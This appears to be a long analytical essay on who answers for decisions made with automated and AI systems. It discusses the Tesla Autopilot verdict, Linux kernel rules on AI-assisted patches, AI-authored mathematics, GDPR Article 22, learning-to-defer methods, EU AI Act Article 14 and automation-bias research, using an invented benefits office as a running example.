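
In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury held both the driver and the company responsible. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot on, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

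In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee 67% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

Tesla has appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That does not follow, because punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct, and a company can behave very badly even if someone else contributed more to the crash. The foundation also argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which is more relevant.

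The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. On the figures above, that cap would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, on its page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. All these briefs are dated 9 July 2026, and the page still lists the appeal as pending.

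McGee and Vasquez made similar mistakes, but McGee was a customer, whereas Vasquez was doing a job that Uber had designed. If anything, Uber had more control over its operator than Tesla had over its driver. Only Tesla had to defend itself before a jury, mainly because Uber settled early. If the verdict survives, companies that rely on a person to watch their system will know that the person's carelessness may not fully excuse them. But the percentages do not show which people at Tesla should have acted differently, so the company would still have to work that out.

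### Signing off code for the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most servers and all Android phones. Thousands of people contribute to it. Each contribution, or patch, carries a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. By adding this line, the person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence.

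The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, sign it off and take full responsibility for it. These duties go well beyond the certificate, which covers where the code came from but not whether it works.

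An AI assistant that finds a possible bug must first try to write a test that triggers it, unless the bug is trivial. If the bug turns out not to be real, the assistant must stop. Otherwise, it must write a fix, build the software, check that the fix works, and identify the maintainers of that part of the kernel. It must also list whatever it could not build or test. The assistant must never send anything itself, so a person has to look at the result and decide whether to submit it.

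The arrangement does well on the four conditions. The submitter has power because nothing is submitted without them. They should have the knowledge too, because the *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tell contributors not to submit anything they do not understand and cannot defend. They can usually take as long as they need, although some employers set deadlines. They also have a motive to be careful, because the maintainers, who are a forum in Bovens's terms, can question them about the code and may reject it without a detailed review if they cannot defend it.

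But a maintainer cannot see whether the submitter read the code. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Sasha Levin, who pushed for a written policy, promised to draft one but did not commit to enforcing it. Another part of the policy has already failed because contributors did not comply. The documentation for Linux 7.1 still asked them to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool they had used. In July 2026 the kernel developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the tag, arguing that not everyone used it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody knew what the information was for. The current rules no longer include the tag, though the general guidelines still ask people to disclose their tools. The sign-off is more obviously useful, because anyone who finds a fault can see whom to ask about it.

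Other projects are stricter. Gentoo, another Linux project, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. NetBSD, a separate operating system, requires its core developers to approve such code in writing, so a second group of people has to answer for letting it in.

### Whether a signature makes people careful

The benefits officer also signs every case, but his signature may achieve much less. A kernel contributor who does not understand a patch can choose not to send it, but the officer has to deal with all 500 recommendations, even those he cannot understand in three minutes.

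In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw the system without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had a choice. If officers react the same way, a signature they cannot refuse to give will not make them feel responsible. But the finding concerns how people felt, and an officer who feels no responsibility might still check carefully for fear of being disciplined.

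Fear can also make reviewers worse. Sterz and colleagues expect that reviewers will often be more attentive if they have to justify their conduct. But reviewers who have to file a report after every override may let a bad recommendation through when they cannot think of a good explanation for rejecting it. Suppose the officer needs 20 minutes to justify each rejection but does not have to justify approvals. His signature would then mainly help the office decide whom to discipline, because rejecting all 100 wrong recommendations would take him more than 33 extra hours a month, while approving them would take none.

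The office could improve this by requiring a short reason for approvals as well as rejections. It could also let the officer mark a case "not reviewed" when he runs out of time, and continue the payment until someone reviews it. His manager would then see how many cases the team cannot handle and have to find more staff or accept the backlog. Some officers might use the mark to avoid difficult cases, but the manager could see that too.

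### Who signs a mathematical proof

Scholarly publishers also need someone who can answer for a text. Many medical journals require every author to have contributed substantially and to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which says that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright (quoted in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age*, 2026). The Association for Computing Machinery requires each author to be "an identifiable human being" (quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*).

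These rules give credit and responsibility to the same people, which works badly when an AI model does most of the work. Mathematicians increasingly face this problem. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) found that the share of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) that acknowledged any use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

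AI companies disagree about whom to name as the author of their results. When OpenAI published a solution to the Erdős unit distance problem, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, it named only "OpenAI" as the author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected to singling out the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, because he considered the result an achievement of the whole company. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, says that specific authors should take credit for results and responsibility for their correctness.

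OpenAI's practice is the easier one to defend, because a company can correct and retract papers. In October it released 722 papers by an unreleased model and said it had checked some more thoroughly than others, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It also published a procedure for revising them. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* reports that OpenAI has since retracted some because of mistakes. But a reader who finds an error still needs a person to write to. Computational Complexity suggests the model of the ATLAS Collaboration, which signed the paper on the Higgs boson with its collective name and listed nearly 3,000 physicists at the end. It also suggests that OpenAI name at least one corresponding author. Listing Claude gives credit to the system that did the work, but people at Anthropic would still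 have to deal with any errors.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, he says he published it before having "mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* reports that Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it, while Terence Tao noted that there is at least a human author to consult.

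Under the kernel's rules, Alpöge could not have submitted this work, because he cannot yet defend every line. That rule would be too strict here, because the computer has already checked the proof and nobody has to rely on his word that it is correct. He can still answer questions about how he and Claude found it, and about whether the Lean code expresses what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. How much a named person has to understand depends on what else guarantees the result. Nothing certifies a decision to stop a benefit payment the way Lean certifies a proof, so somebody has to understand the case.

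Computational Complexity also describes a hypothetical case in which a mathematician writes a paper by email with a student and discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. It concludes that the student should not be an author. An officer who passes on recommendations without reading them contributes about as much as this student, but his employer has a reason to keep his name on the decision, because complainants then have someone to blame.

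### Who answers for what in the benefits office

In the invented office, a fair assignment might cover the threshold, meaning how strong the evidence must be before the tool recommends stopping a payment.

| Decision | Who answers | Power they need | What they need to know | What could distort their motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the tool | Head of the office | To refuse the purchase or end the contract | The provider's test results, and the tool's error rate on the office's own cases | Having promised savings |
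| Setting the threshold | Head of payments | To change it without asking the provider | How many right and wrong recommendations each setting produces | A target for money saved |
| Stopping one payment | The officer, if he has time to consider the case; otherwise the head of payments | To reject or postpone | The records behind the recommendation, and the claimant's side | A target for clearing the queue |
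| Suspending the tool | A duty manager outside the payments team, with a named deputy | To turn it off the same day | Complaints, reversed decisions, sudden changes in the number of recommendations | Having chosen the tool, or needing its savings |

The officer answers for a stopped payment only if he had enough time to review it, because he does not control his workload. If the head of payments gives him 25 hours a month for work that needs 125, she has decided that he will not consider most cases properly, and she should answer for the mistakes he had no time to find.

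Someone other than the buyer should be able to suspend the tool, because the person who chose it has a reason to want it to succeed. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a recruiter who has to pick the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. But a duty manager who does not depend on the savings might suspend the tool too readily. If each payment is €600, a month's suspension could cost the office up to €240,000 in payments it should have stopped, so she also has to be able to justify turning the tool off.

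Marta's case involves all four people. The head of the office answers for buying a tool that does not compare dates of birth, and for getting the provider to fix it. The head of payments answers for the officer's workload and for what his screen shows him. The officer answers for what he did with the information he had. The duty manager answers for whether the tool keeps running until the provider fixes it. Each of them might wait for one of the others to reply to Marta, so the office should give her a single name. The head of payments is a good choice because she can restore the money and require the officer to explain what he did.

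These duties belong to posts, so they pass to a new person when someone leaves. The office should require a new head of payments to confirm or change the threshold within a few weeks of arriving. Otherwise the tool may keep stopping payments at a setting that nobody still working there chose.

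## Deciding what the system may do alone and when it must hand over

If an officer has only 25 hours a month, he cannot spend 15 minutes on each of 500 cases. His manager, the head of payments, can find more staff, accept rushed reviews, or let the tool handle some cases by itself. If she chooses the tool, she has to decide which cases it may handle and what happens to the others.

### Five ways to divide the work

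The table compares five arrangements for the office's 500 monthly cases. The times are invented.

| What the system does | Who made the decision | Human time per month | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs: shows records that may matter | The officer | 167 hours (20 minutes per case) | The screen leaves out something important |
| Recommends an outcome | The officer, if he works through the case himself | 125 hours (15 minutes per case) | He starts from the tool's answer and looks for reasons to agree |
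| Acts after approval | The officer, if he considered the case; otherwise whoever set his workload | 25 hours (3 minutes per case) | He approves without reading |
| Acts unless vetoed | Mostly whoever set the default and the deadline | 8 hours (1 minute per case) | The deadline passes and nobody has looked |
| Acts alone, with later sampling | Whoever gave the system its authority | 12.5 hours (15 minutes for each of 50 cases) | People suffer harm before anyone checks, and most mistakes fall outside the sample |

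The office says its tool recommends, but the officer can only approve or reject, so the arrangement is the third. If the tool only recommended, he could also reduce Marta's payment, or write to her and wait for a reply. Even a tool that only informs has some influence, because it determines whose file he opens. Marta's officer saw another woman's earnings without a date of birth, and he might have made the same mistake even without a recommendation.

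Requiring an officer's approval and giving him a veto lead to different results when he is away. Suppose he is ill for a week, and in that time the tool flags 125 payments to stop, 25 of them wrongly. If the tool needs his approval to stop a payment, all 125 continue, including the 100 that should have stopped. If it can stop a payment unless he objects, all 125 stop, and 25 people wrongly lose their money.

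Sampling can make good use of the officer's time. In 12.5 hours he could spend 90 seconds on each of the 500 cases or 15 minutes on each of 50. The 50 would contain about 10 of the 100 mistakes, and if he traced one of them to the name matching, the office could search for every other claimant with the same problem. But people whose payments stopped because of a rarer fault that the sample missed would get no help unless they complained.

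One system can work under several arrangements. An AI agent at the office might send reminders alone, request documents alone while a human later checks a sample, and suspend payments only after approval. A permission prompt, which makes an agent ask before a risky step, is an approval arrangement for a single action. Dividing the work like this is dangerous because a series of minor steps can do serious harm. Artzt and deVadoss warn in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that when several agents work in a chain, later agents may treat an earlier agent's mistake as a fact and do something irreversible before a human has reviewed the whole chain. One agent might attribute the other woman's job to Marta, a second might calculate how much Marta owes, and a third might draft a demand for repayment. An officer who approves only the demand would see a correct calculation based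 on somebody else's wages.

### How to choose

Five considerations matter most.

- **Reversibility.** The office can withdraw a mistaken reminder with an apology. It can also pay Marta back, but it cannot restore a tenancy she lost in the meantime. An action is also reversible only if somebody notices the mistake.
- **Severity.** Stopping someone's only income can do far more damage than delaying a form.
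- **Speed.** A self-driving car cannot wait for approval before it brakes. A bank cannot have an employee examine every card payment, but it can let a system block a suspicious one and have a person look at it afterwards. Urgency therefore justifies a temporary automatic step more easily than a final one.
- **Number of cases.** A large number makes individual review expensive, but it also means that one fault in the system can hurt many people before anyone finds it.
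- **Rights.** If the law entitles claimants to a hearing before they lose a benefit, the office cannot skip the hearing because the tool is accurate.

These considerations often conflict. At the benefits office, the number of cases favours automation, but the severity of a mistake counts against it. It makes sense to begin with rights, because they may rule out some arrangements altogether, and then to limit what the system may do alone according to how severe and reversible its mistakes would be. The choice among the remaining arrangements can then depend on speed and the number of cases. Artzt and deVadoss similarly want human review at clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions about jobs, housing, healthcare, finance and public benefits.

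If each payment is €600 a month, holding every case for an extra week also costs the office roughly €60,000 a month in payments to the 400 people who are no longer entitled to them. This is a reason to hire officers, and perhaps to automate decisions that favour the claimant, such as restarting a payment once a missing document arrives. A mistake in these decisions costs the office money but leaves nobody without an income.

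### When a signed decision still counts as automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts some of these arrangements. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation cannot always avoid this rule by having an employee sign each decision, as the German credit agency SCHUFA discovered.

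SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sells them to banks and other businesses. A woman known in the proceedings as OQ was refused a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, calling these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

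The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automatic. As for the effects, the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself the decision. A bank employee's signature on the refusal therefore makes no difference, because the automated decision came earlier.

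The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not obtain the additional information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions, because SCHUFA would not have to provide it and the bank generally would not have it.

Marta's lawyer could apply the same reasoning to the benefits tool. If the officer approves all 500 recommendations, the recommendations determine the outcome at least as firmly as the scores did. If he carefully rejects the 100 wrong ones, the office still follows four out of five, and the judgment sets no percentage at which recommendations count as determining the outcome. A percentage would be a poor test, since a careful officer would approve nearly everything from a nearly perfect tool. The office could also point out that it runs the tool and stops the payment, so Marta does not fall between two organisations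 as OQ did. There is a good case for extending the ruling to a single organisation, but the ruling does not settle the question.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, observes that the result depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score. The law could therefore treat two offices with identical software differently if only one gives its officers time to disagree.

If Article 22 does apply, the court treats it as a ban, so Marta would be protected without having to object first. The ban has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A benefits office would normally need a law that authorises the decision. According to the CJEU, that law must require measures to minimise errors and correct inaccurate data, and must at least let claimants obtain human intervention, give their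 side and challenge the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on health data, which a benefits office often holds.

A pending amendment may change the wording of Article 22. It is part of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission wanted the article to list when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that this would move away from the general ban. The three exceptions would have stayed, but a company could have relied on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

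The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has been less keen on the new structure. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the campaign group EDRi welcomed signs that the Council had dropped it. A Council draft from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again described a right, though its preamble kept the Commission's point about contracts. The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the existing Article 22 still applies. The change to the contract exception would matter more to banks than to a benefits office, because a benefits office stops payments under a statute rather than a contract.

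### The reject rule

An organisation can let the system decide the easy cases and hand the rest to a person, which researchers call deferral. The basic rule comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters and published it in 1957 and 1970. Suppose a machine assigns a probability of 0.7 to a smudged character being an 8. If it answers "8", it has a 0.3 probability of being wrong. Chow's rule is to reject the character, leaving it to someone else, whenever the probability of being wrong is greater than the cost of rejecting it, measured as a fraction of the cost of a mistake.

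Chow's rule looks only at the machine's uncertainty and treats the cost of rejection as fixed. But people also make mistakes, and they make more of them in some cases than in others. A better rule is to hand a case over when

the model's expected error > the human's expected error + the cost of review.

Suppose a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and the officer's review of a case as a loss of 0.05. If the officer has a 0.10 probability of being wrong about the case, handing it over has an expected loss of 0.15. The tool should therefore hand the case over if its own expected error is 0.30, but not if it is 0.08.

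The two rules disagree when a case is hard for both the tool and the officer. Suppose a claimant's income comes from a foreign pension scheme that the officer does not understand, so the officer's expected error is 0.40 while the tool's is still 0.30. With a fixed threshold of 0.15, Chow's rule would send the case to the officer. The better rule would leave it with the tool, because 0.30 is less than 0.45. Neither result is very good for the claimant. It would be better for the office to ask for the scheme's documents before deciding, but somebody has to add that option to a rule that only chooses between the tool and the officer.

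### Learning when to defer

To use the better rule, the system needs an estimate of how well the person would do. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed "learning to defer". They trained a model to account for the decision-maker who would receive its difficult cases, including that person's biases and any information the person had that the model lacked. The aim was to make the combined decisions of model and person accurate and fair. A model trained this way can be poor at cases that the person handles well, because it can pass those cases on.

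In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag developed a widely used method for training a model to defer to a human expert. Each training example includes the facts of the case, the correct answer and the expert's answer. If the possible answers are "stop" and "continue", the model can also choose "defer". Training always rewards it for choosing the correct answer, and also rewards it for deferring on examples the expert got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the method is consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model it leads to the best possible rule. If deferring carries no penalty, that rule is to defer whenever the expert is more likely than the model to be right.

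The benefits office would have trouble collecting this data. It knows what its officers decided, but often finds out that a decision was wrong only if the claimant appeals. If it counted every decision without an appeal as correct, the model would learn that officers are reliable with claimants who are too ill or too discouraged to complain. To get accurate data, the office would have to pay experienced staff to re-examine a random sample of old cases.

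Later researchers have tried to make the method more practical. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists extensions to several experts, to experts who were not part of the training, and to models that are already trained. It also mentions a 2025 method by DeSalvo and colleagues that reduces the cost of training data by asking only some of the experts about each example. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) deals with a shortage of examples, which an office would face whenever it hired a new officer.

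*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested whether a system can learn whom to ask. In one experiment, the researchers used small photographs in ten categories and turned labels from real people into three artificial experts, each knowledgeable about four categories. Asking an expert always carried a penalty, which was 1 for a wrong answer and about 0.05 for a correct one. The experts their method chose were right substantially more often than those chosen by a simpler method, which picked an expert at random whenever the model's confidence was below 0.5. Because some of the experts' categories overlapped, none of the three was knowledgeable about dogs, and no method of choosing among them could have fixed that. The office would have the same problem with foreign pensions until it trained or hired someone who understood them.

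### What the calculation leaves out

The review cost of 0.05 depends on how bad the office thinks a mistake is. If a mistake costs €600, the amount of one payment, a review at 0.05 costs €30. If the office also counts the risk that a claimant loses their home and puts the cost of a mistake at €3,000, the same €30 review counts as only 0.01, and the total falls from 0.15 to 0.11. A case in which the tool's expected error is 0.12 would then go to the officer instead of staying with the tool. The formula also treats wrongly stopping and wrongly continuing a payment as equally bad unless someone gives them different costs, and it gives no weight to Susienka's argument that people deserve a human decision about something as serious as their only income.

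The tool's estimate of its error may also be wrong. Suppose it gives 100 recommendations an expected error of 0.30 and the other 400 an expected error of 0.08. It hands over the 100, and the officer spends his 25 hours on them, 15 minutes each. If these estimates are right, the 400 contain 32 mistakes and the officer makes 10, so the total falls from 100 to 42.

But the office knows that 100 of the 500 recommendations are wrong, and the tool's estimates account for only 62. If its estimate of 30 mistakes in the hard cases is right, the 400 supposedly easy cases must contain the other 70. Their true error rate is 0.175, which is above 0.15, so under the office's rule an officer should have reviewed all of them. The tool is miscalibrated, meaning that its stated confidence does not match how often it is right. Marta's case is probably one of the 70. Her name matches the employment record exactly,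 so the tool gives her case a low chance of error, and a system that hands over only the cases rated uncertain will not send hers to an officer.

More sophisticated training does not necessarily solve this. Verma and Nalisnick showed in 2022 that Mozannar and Sontag's method can produce badly calibrated estimates of how likely the expert is to be right, and they proposed a different training method to correct them. Whichever method it uses, the office should regularly review a random sample of the cases the tool kept. If it checked 40 of the 400 cases each month, it would find about 7 mistakes where the tool's estimates predict 3, and after a few months the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

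The officer's error rate can also change. If the office measured his 0.10 on an ordinary mix of cases, that figure may be too low for a pile of only difficult ones. At 0.25, his total with the cost of review would be 0.30, the same as the tool's, and handing over the 100 hard cases would achieve nothing. His error rate also depends on how many cases he receives. If an update made the tool hand over 200 cases a month, he would have seven and a half minutes for each and would probably make more mistakes, but the formula would still use the old figure.

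Some recent research addresses these problems. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers experts who become overloaded when too many cases arrive at once. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) concerns experts whose performance changes, and cites a method that accounts for fatigue. It is hard to predict whether a reviewer will get better or worse. An officer who sees only unusual cases may become very good at them, or may forget what an ordinary case looks like and start to find everything suspicious. He also loses the easy cases that used to give him a rest. These methods can distribute the work more sensibly, but they cannot make up for having too few officers.

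### Answering for the threshold

Under this arrangement, the officer cannot answer for the 400 cases he never sees. Whoever set the rule for handing cases over decided that nobody would review them beforehand, and should answer for all of them. In the benefits office that is the head of payments, who already decides how strong the evidence must be before the tool recommends a stop. If she accepts the tool's estimates, she is accepting about 32 wrongly stopped payments a month, and she should be able to explain why the officer's time was better spent elsewhere. If the real number is 70, she should be able to explain how she checked the estimates. Artzt and deVadoss similarly think that when an organisation lets an AI agent act without prior review, its legal duties should follow from that choice.

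The provider may have supplied the threshold as a default. If the office could have changed it and had the information to do so sensibly, keeping the default was also a choice. If the provider fixed the threshold or hid the error estimates behind it, the provider has more to explain, but the office still has to explain why it bought a tool whose most important setting it could not control.

The office would also need a law authorising the tool to stop the 400 payments alone, because these are clearly automated decisions that no officer reviews. Without such a law, it could still use the tool's estimates to decide how long the officer spends on each case, with 15 minutes for a doubtful case and five for one that looks easy. That would take about 58 hours a month, which is more than twice the time the officer has now but less than half of what full consideration of every case would require.

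The head of payments will be tempted to raise the threshold when work piles up. If she raises it from 0.15 to 0.35, the tool hands no cases to the officer, and all 100 mistakes go through without a signature. Dismissing the officer would have the same effect on claimants, but it would need a meeting, a budget line and probably a talk with the union. The office should make changing the threshold at least as hard to approve as cutting staff.

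## Making human review more than a formality

Handing a case to an officer protects the claimant only if the officer examines it properly. The EU AI Act will soon require providers of high-risk systems to make proper examination possible. Experiments suggest this will be difficult, because people who check a machine's output often accept its errors and reject its correct answers.

### What Article 14 requires

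Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems, which would normally include the benefits tool. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has five paragraphs:

1. Providers must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
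3. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both.
4. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe stop.
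5. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. This does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers judge each match separately. Suppose each misses one false match in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one false match in 25. But the second check adds almost nothing if both simply trust the same high similarity score.

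Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when evidence contradicts it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 of the Act is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the provider only has to enable reviewers to remain aware of the bias, not to reduce it. The provider also has limited influence over the bias, because reviewers work in the deployer's offices and to its deadlines. The deployer has a separate duty to choose competent people and support them, but that duty does not mention the bias.

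A breach would be hard to prove, because showing that automation bias distorted a decision requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. In Marta's case, the payment clearly should have continued, but the right decision is much less clear when a hiring tool ranks candidates and the provider and the employer disagree about what is fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

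A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), goes a little further by recommending training and a mode that inserts deliberate errors to test whether reviewers notice them. But in its passage on automation bias, AESIA also says that final responsibility lies with the people who interact with the system. In the benefits office, that would make the officer answer for a screen and a workload that other people chose.

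Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union had planned to apply it and the other rules on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set later dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit, education and public benefits. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

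Marta may have to wait even longer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the provider launched the benefits tool in 2026 and did not significantly change its design, the office could lawfully use it until August 2030 without the features Article 14 requires. After that, the office could not avoid the rules by pointing to its officer's involvement, because under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk.

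### How well people check machines

Governments often defend an algorithm by promising that a person will check it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green compared these policies with the available research and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the promised protection.

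People sometimes trust a system too much and sometimes override it when they shouldn't. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and so detained more people. An officer who overrides the benefits tool more often is therefore not necessarily a better reviewer.

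Green's evidence, some of it from his own experiments, concerned older tools. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, estimated the size of the problem by combining 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, few of which involved generative AI. They repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and analyse an almost entirely new set of studies, all on generative AI.

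| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The figures are in standard deviations. In both analyses, people did better with AI than alone, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The −0.35 figure is based on only 171 results, because most of the newer experiments didn't test the AI alone. Results also differ widely between experiments.

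Two tasks from one experiment in the 2024 analysis show how this can happen. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the machine. Across all the experiments, adding a person to a stronger AI lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations, while adding an AI to a stronger person raised it by 0.46.

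The officer chooses between fixed options, and the 2024 analysis found losses in tasks of that kind. It found signs of a gain when people created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could have been chance. These results do not show that the office should let the tool decide alone. The averages treat all mistakes of a given kind alike, but losing one's only income is worse than being paid for a month too long. The office also cannot tell whether the officer or the tool decides better until it has measured both. The results suggest that the officer will add most where he knows something the tool does not, for instance that a claimant was in hospital.

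### Following fair and unfair advice alike

Reviewers can let a system's bias through even if they do not trust it much. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran for the European Commission's research centre. First, 528 people did timed sums and played a game that tested whether they would repay a loan. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if the people they chose performed well.

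The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. One had no AI, one had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed both kinds of advice equally. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

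Yet the participants did not follow the AI blindly. Even when it clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance, although most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues see this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the AI's small influence, repeated in the same direction over thousands of choices, changed who got the job or the loan.

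This casts doubt on Article 14's reliance on awareness. The participants knew what was wrong with the generic AI but followed it as much as the fair one. The study has limits, since it warned participants about discrimination rather than automation bias and used an online game with payments of a few euros instead of real hiring decisions. Even so, a paragraph in the benefits tool's manual probably would not work better.

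Follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals showed that they tended to put their company's interests above their own idea of fairness, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving them that guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases. Such data would also help the benefits officer, who never learns which of the payments he stopped should have continued.

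### Approving what a coding agent does

Programmers who use coding agents face the same problem many times a day. They have to review the code an agent writes and respond to its requests to run commands, open files or install software. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers found unfamiliar code from an agent hard to review, and sometimes took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This is risky because tests only cover what somebody thought to test.

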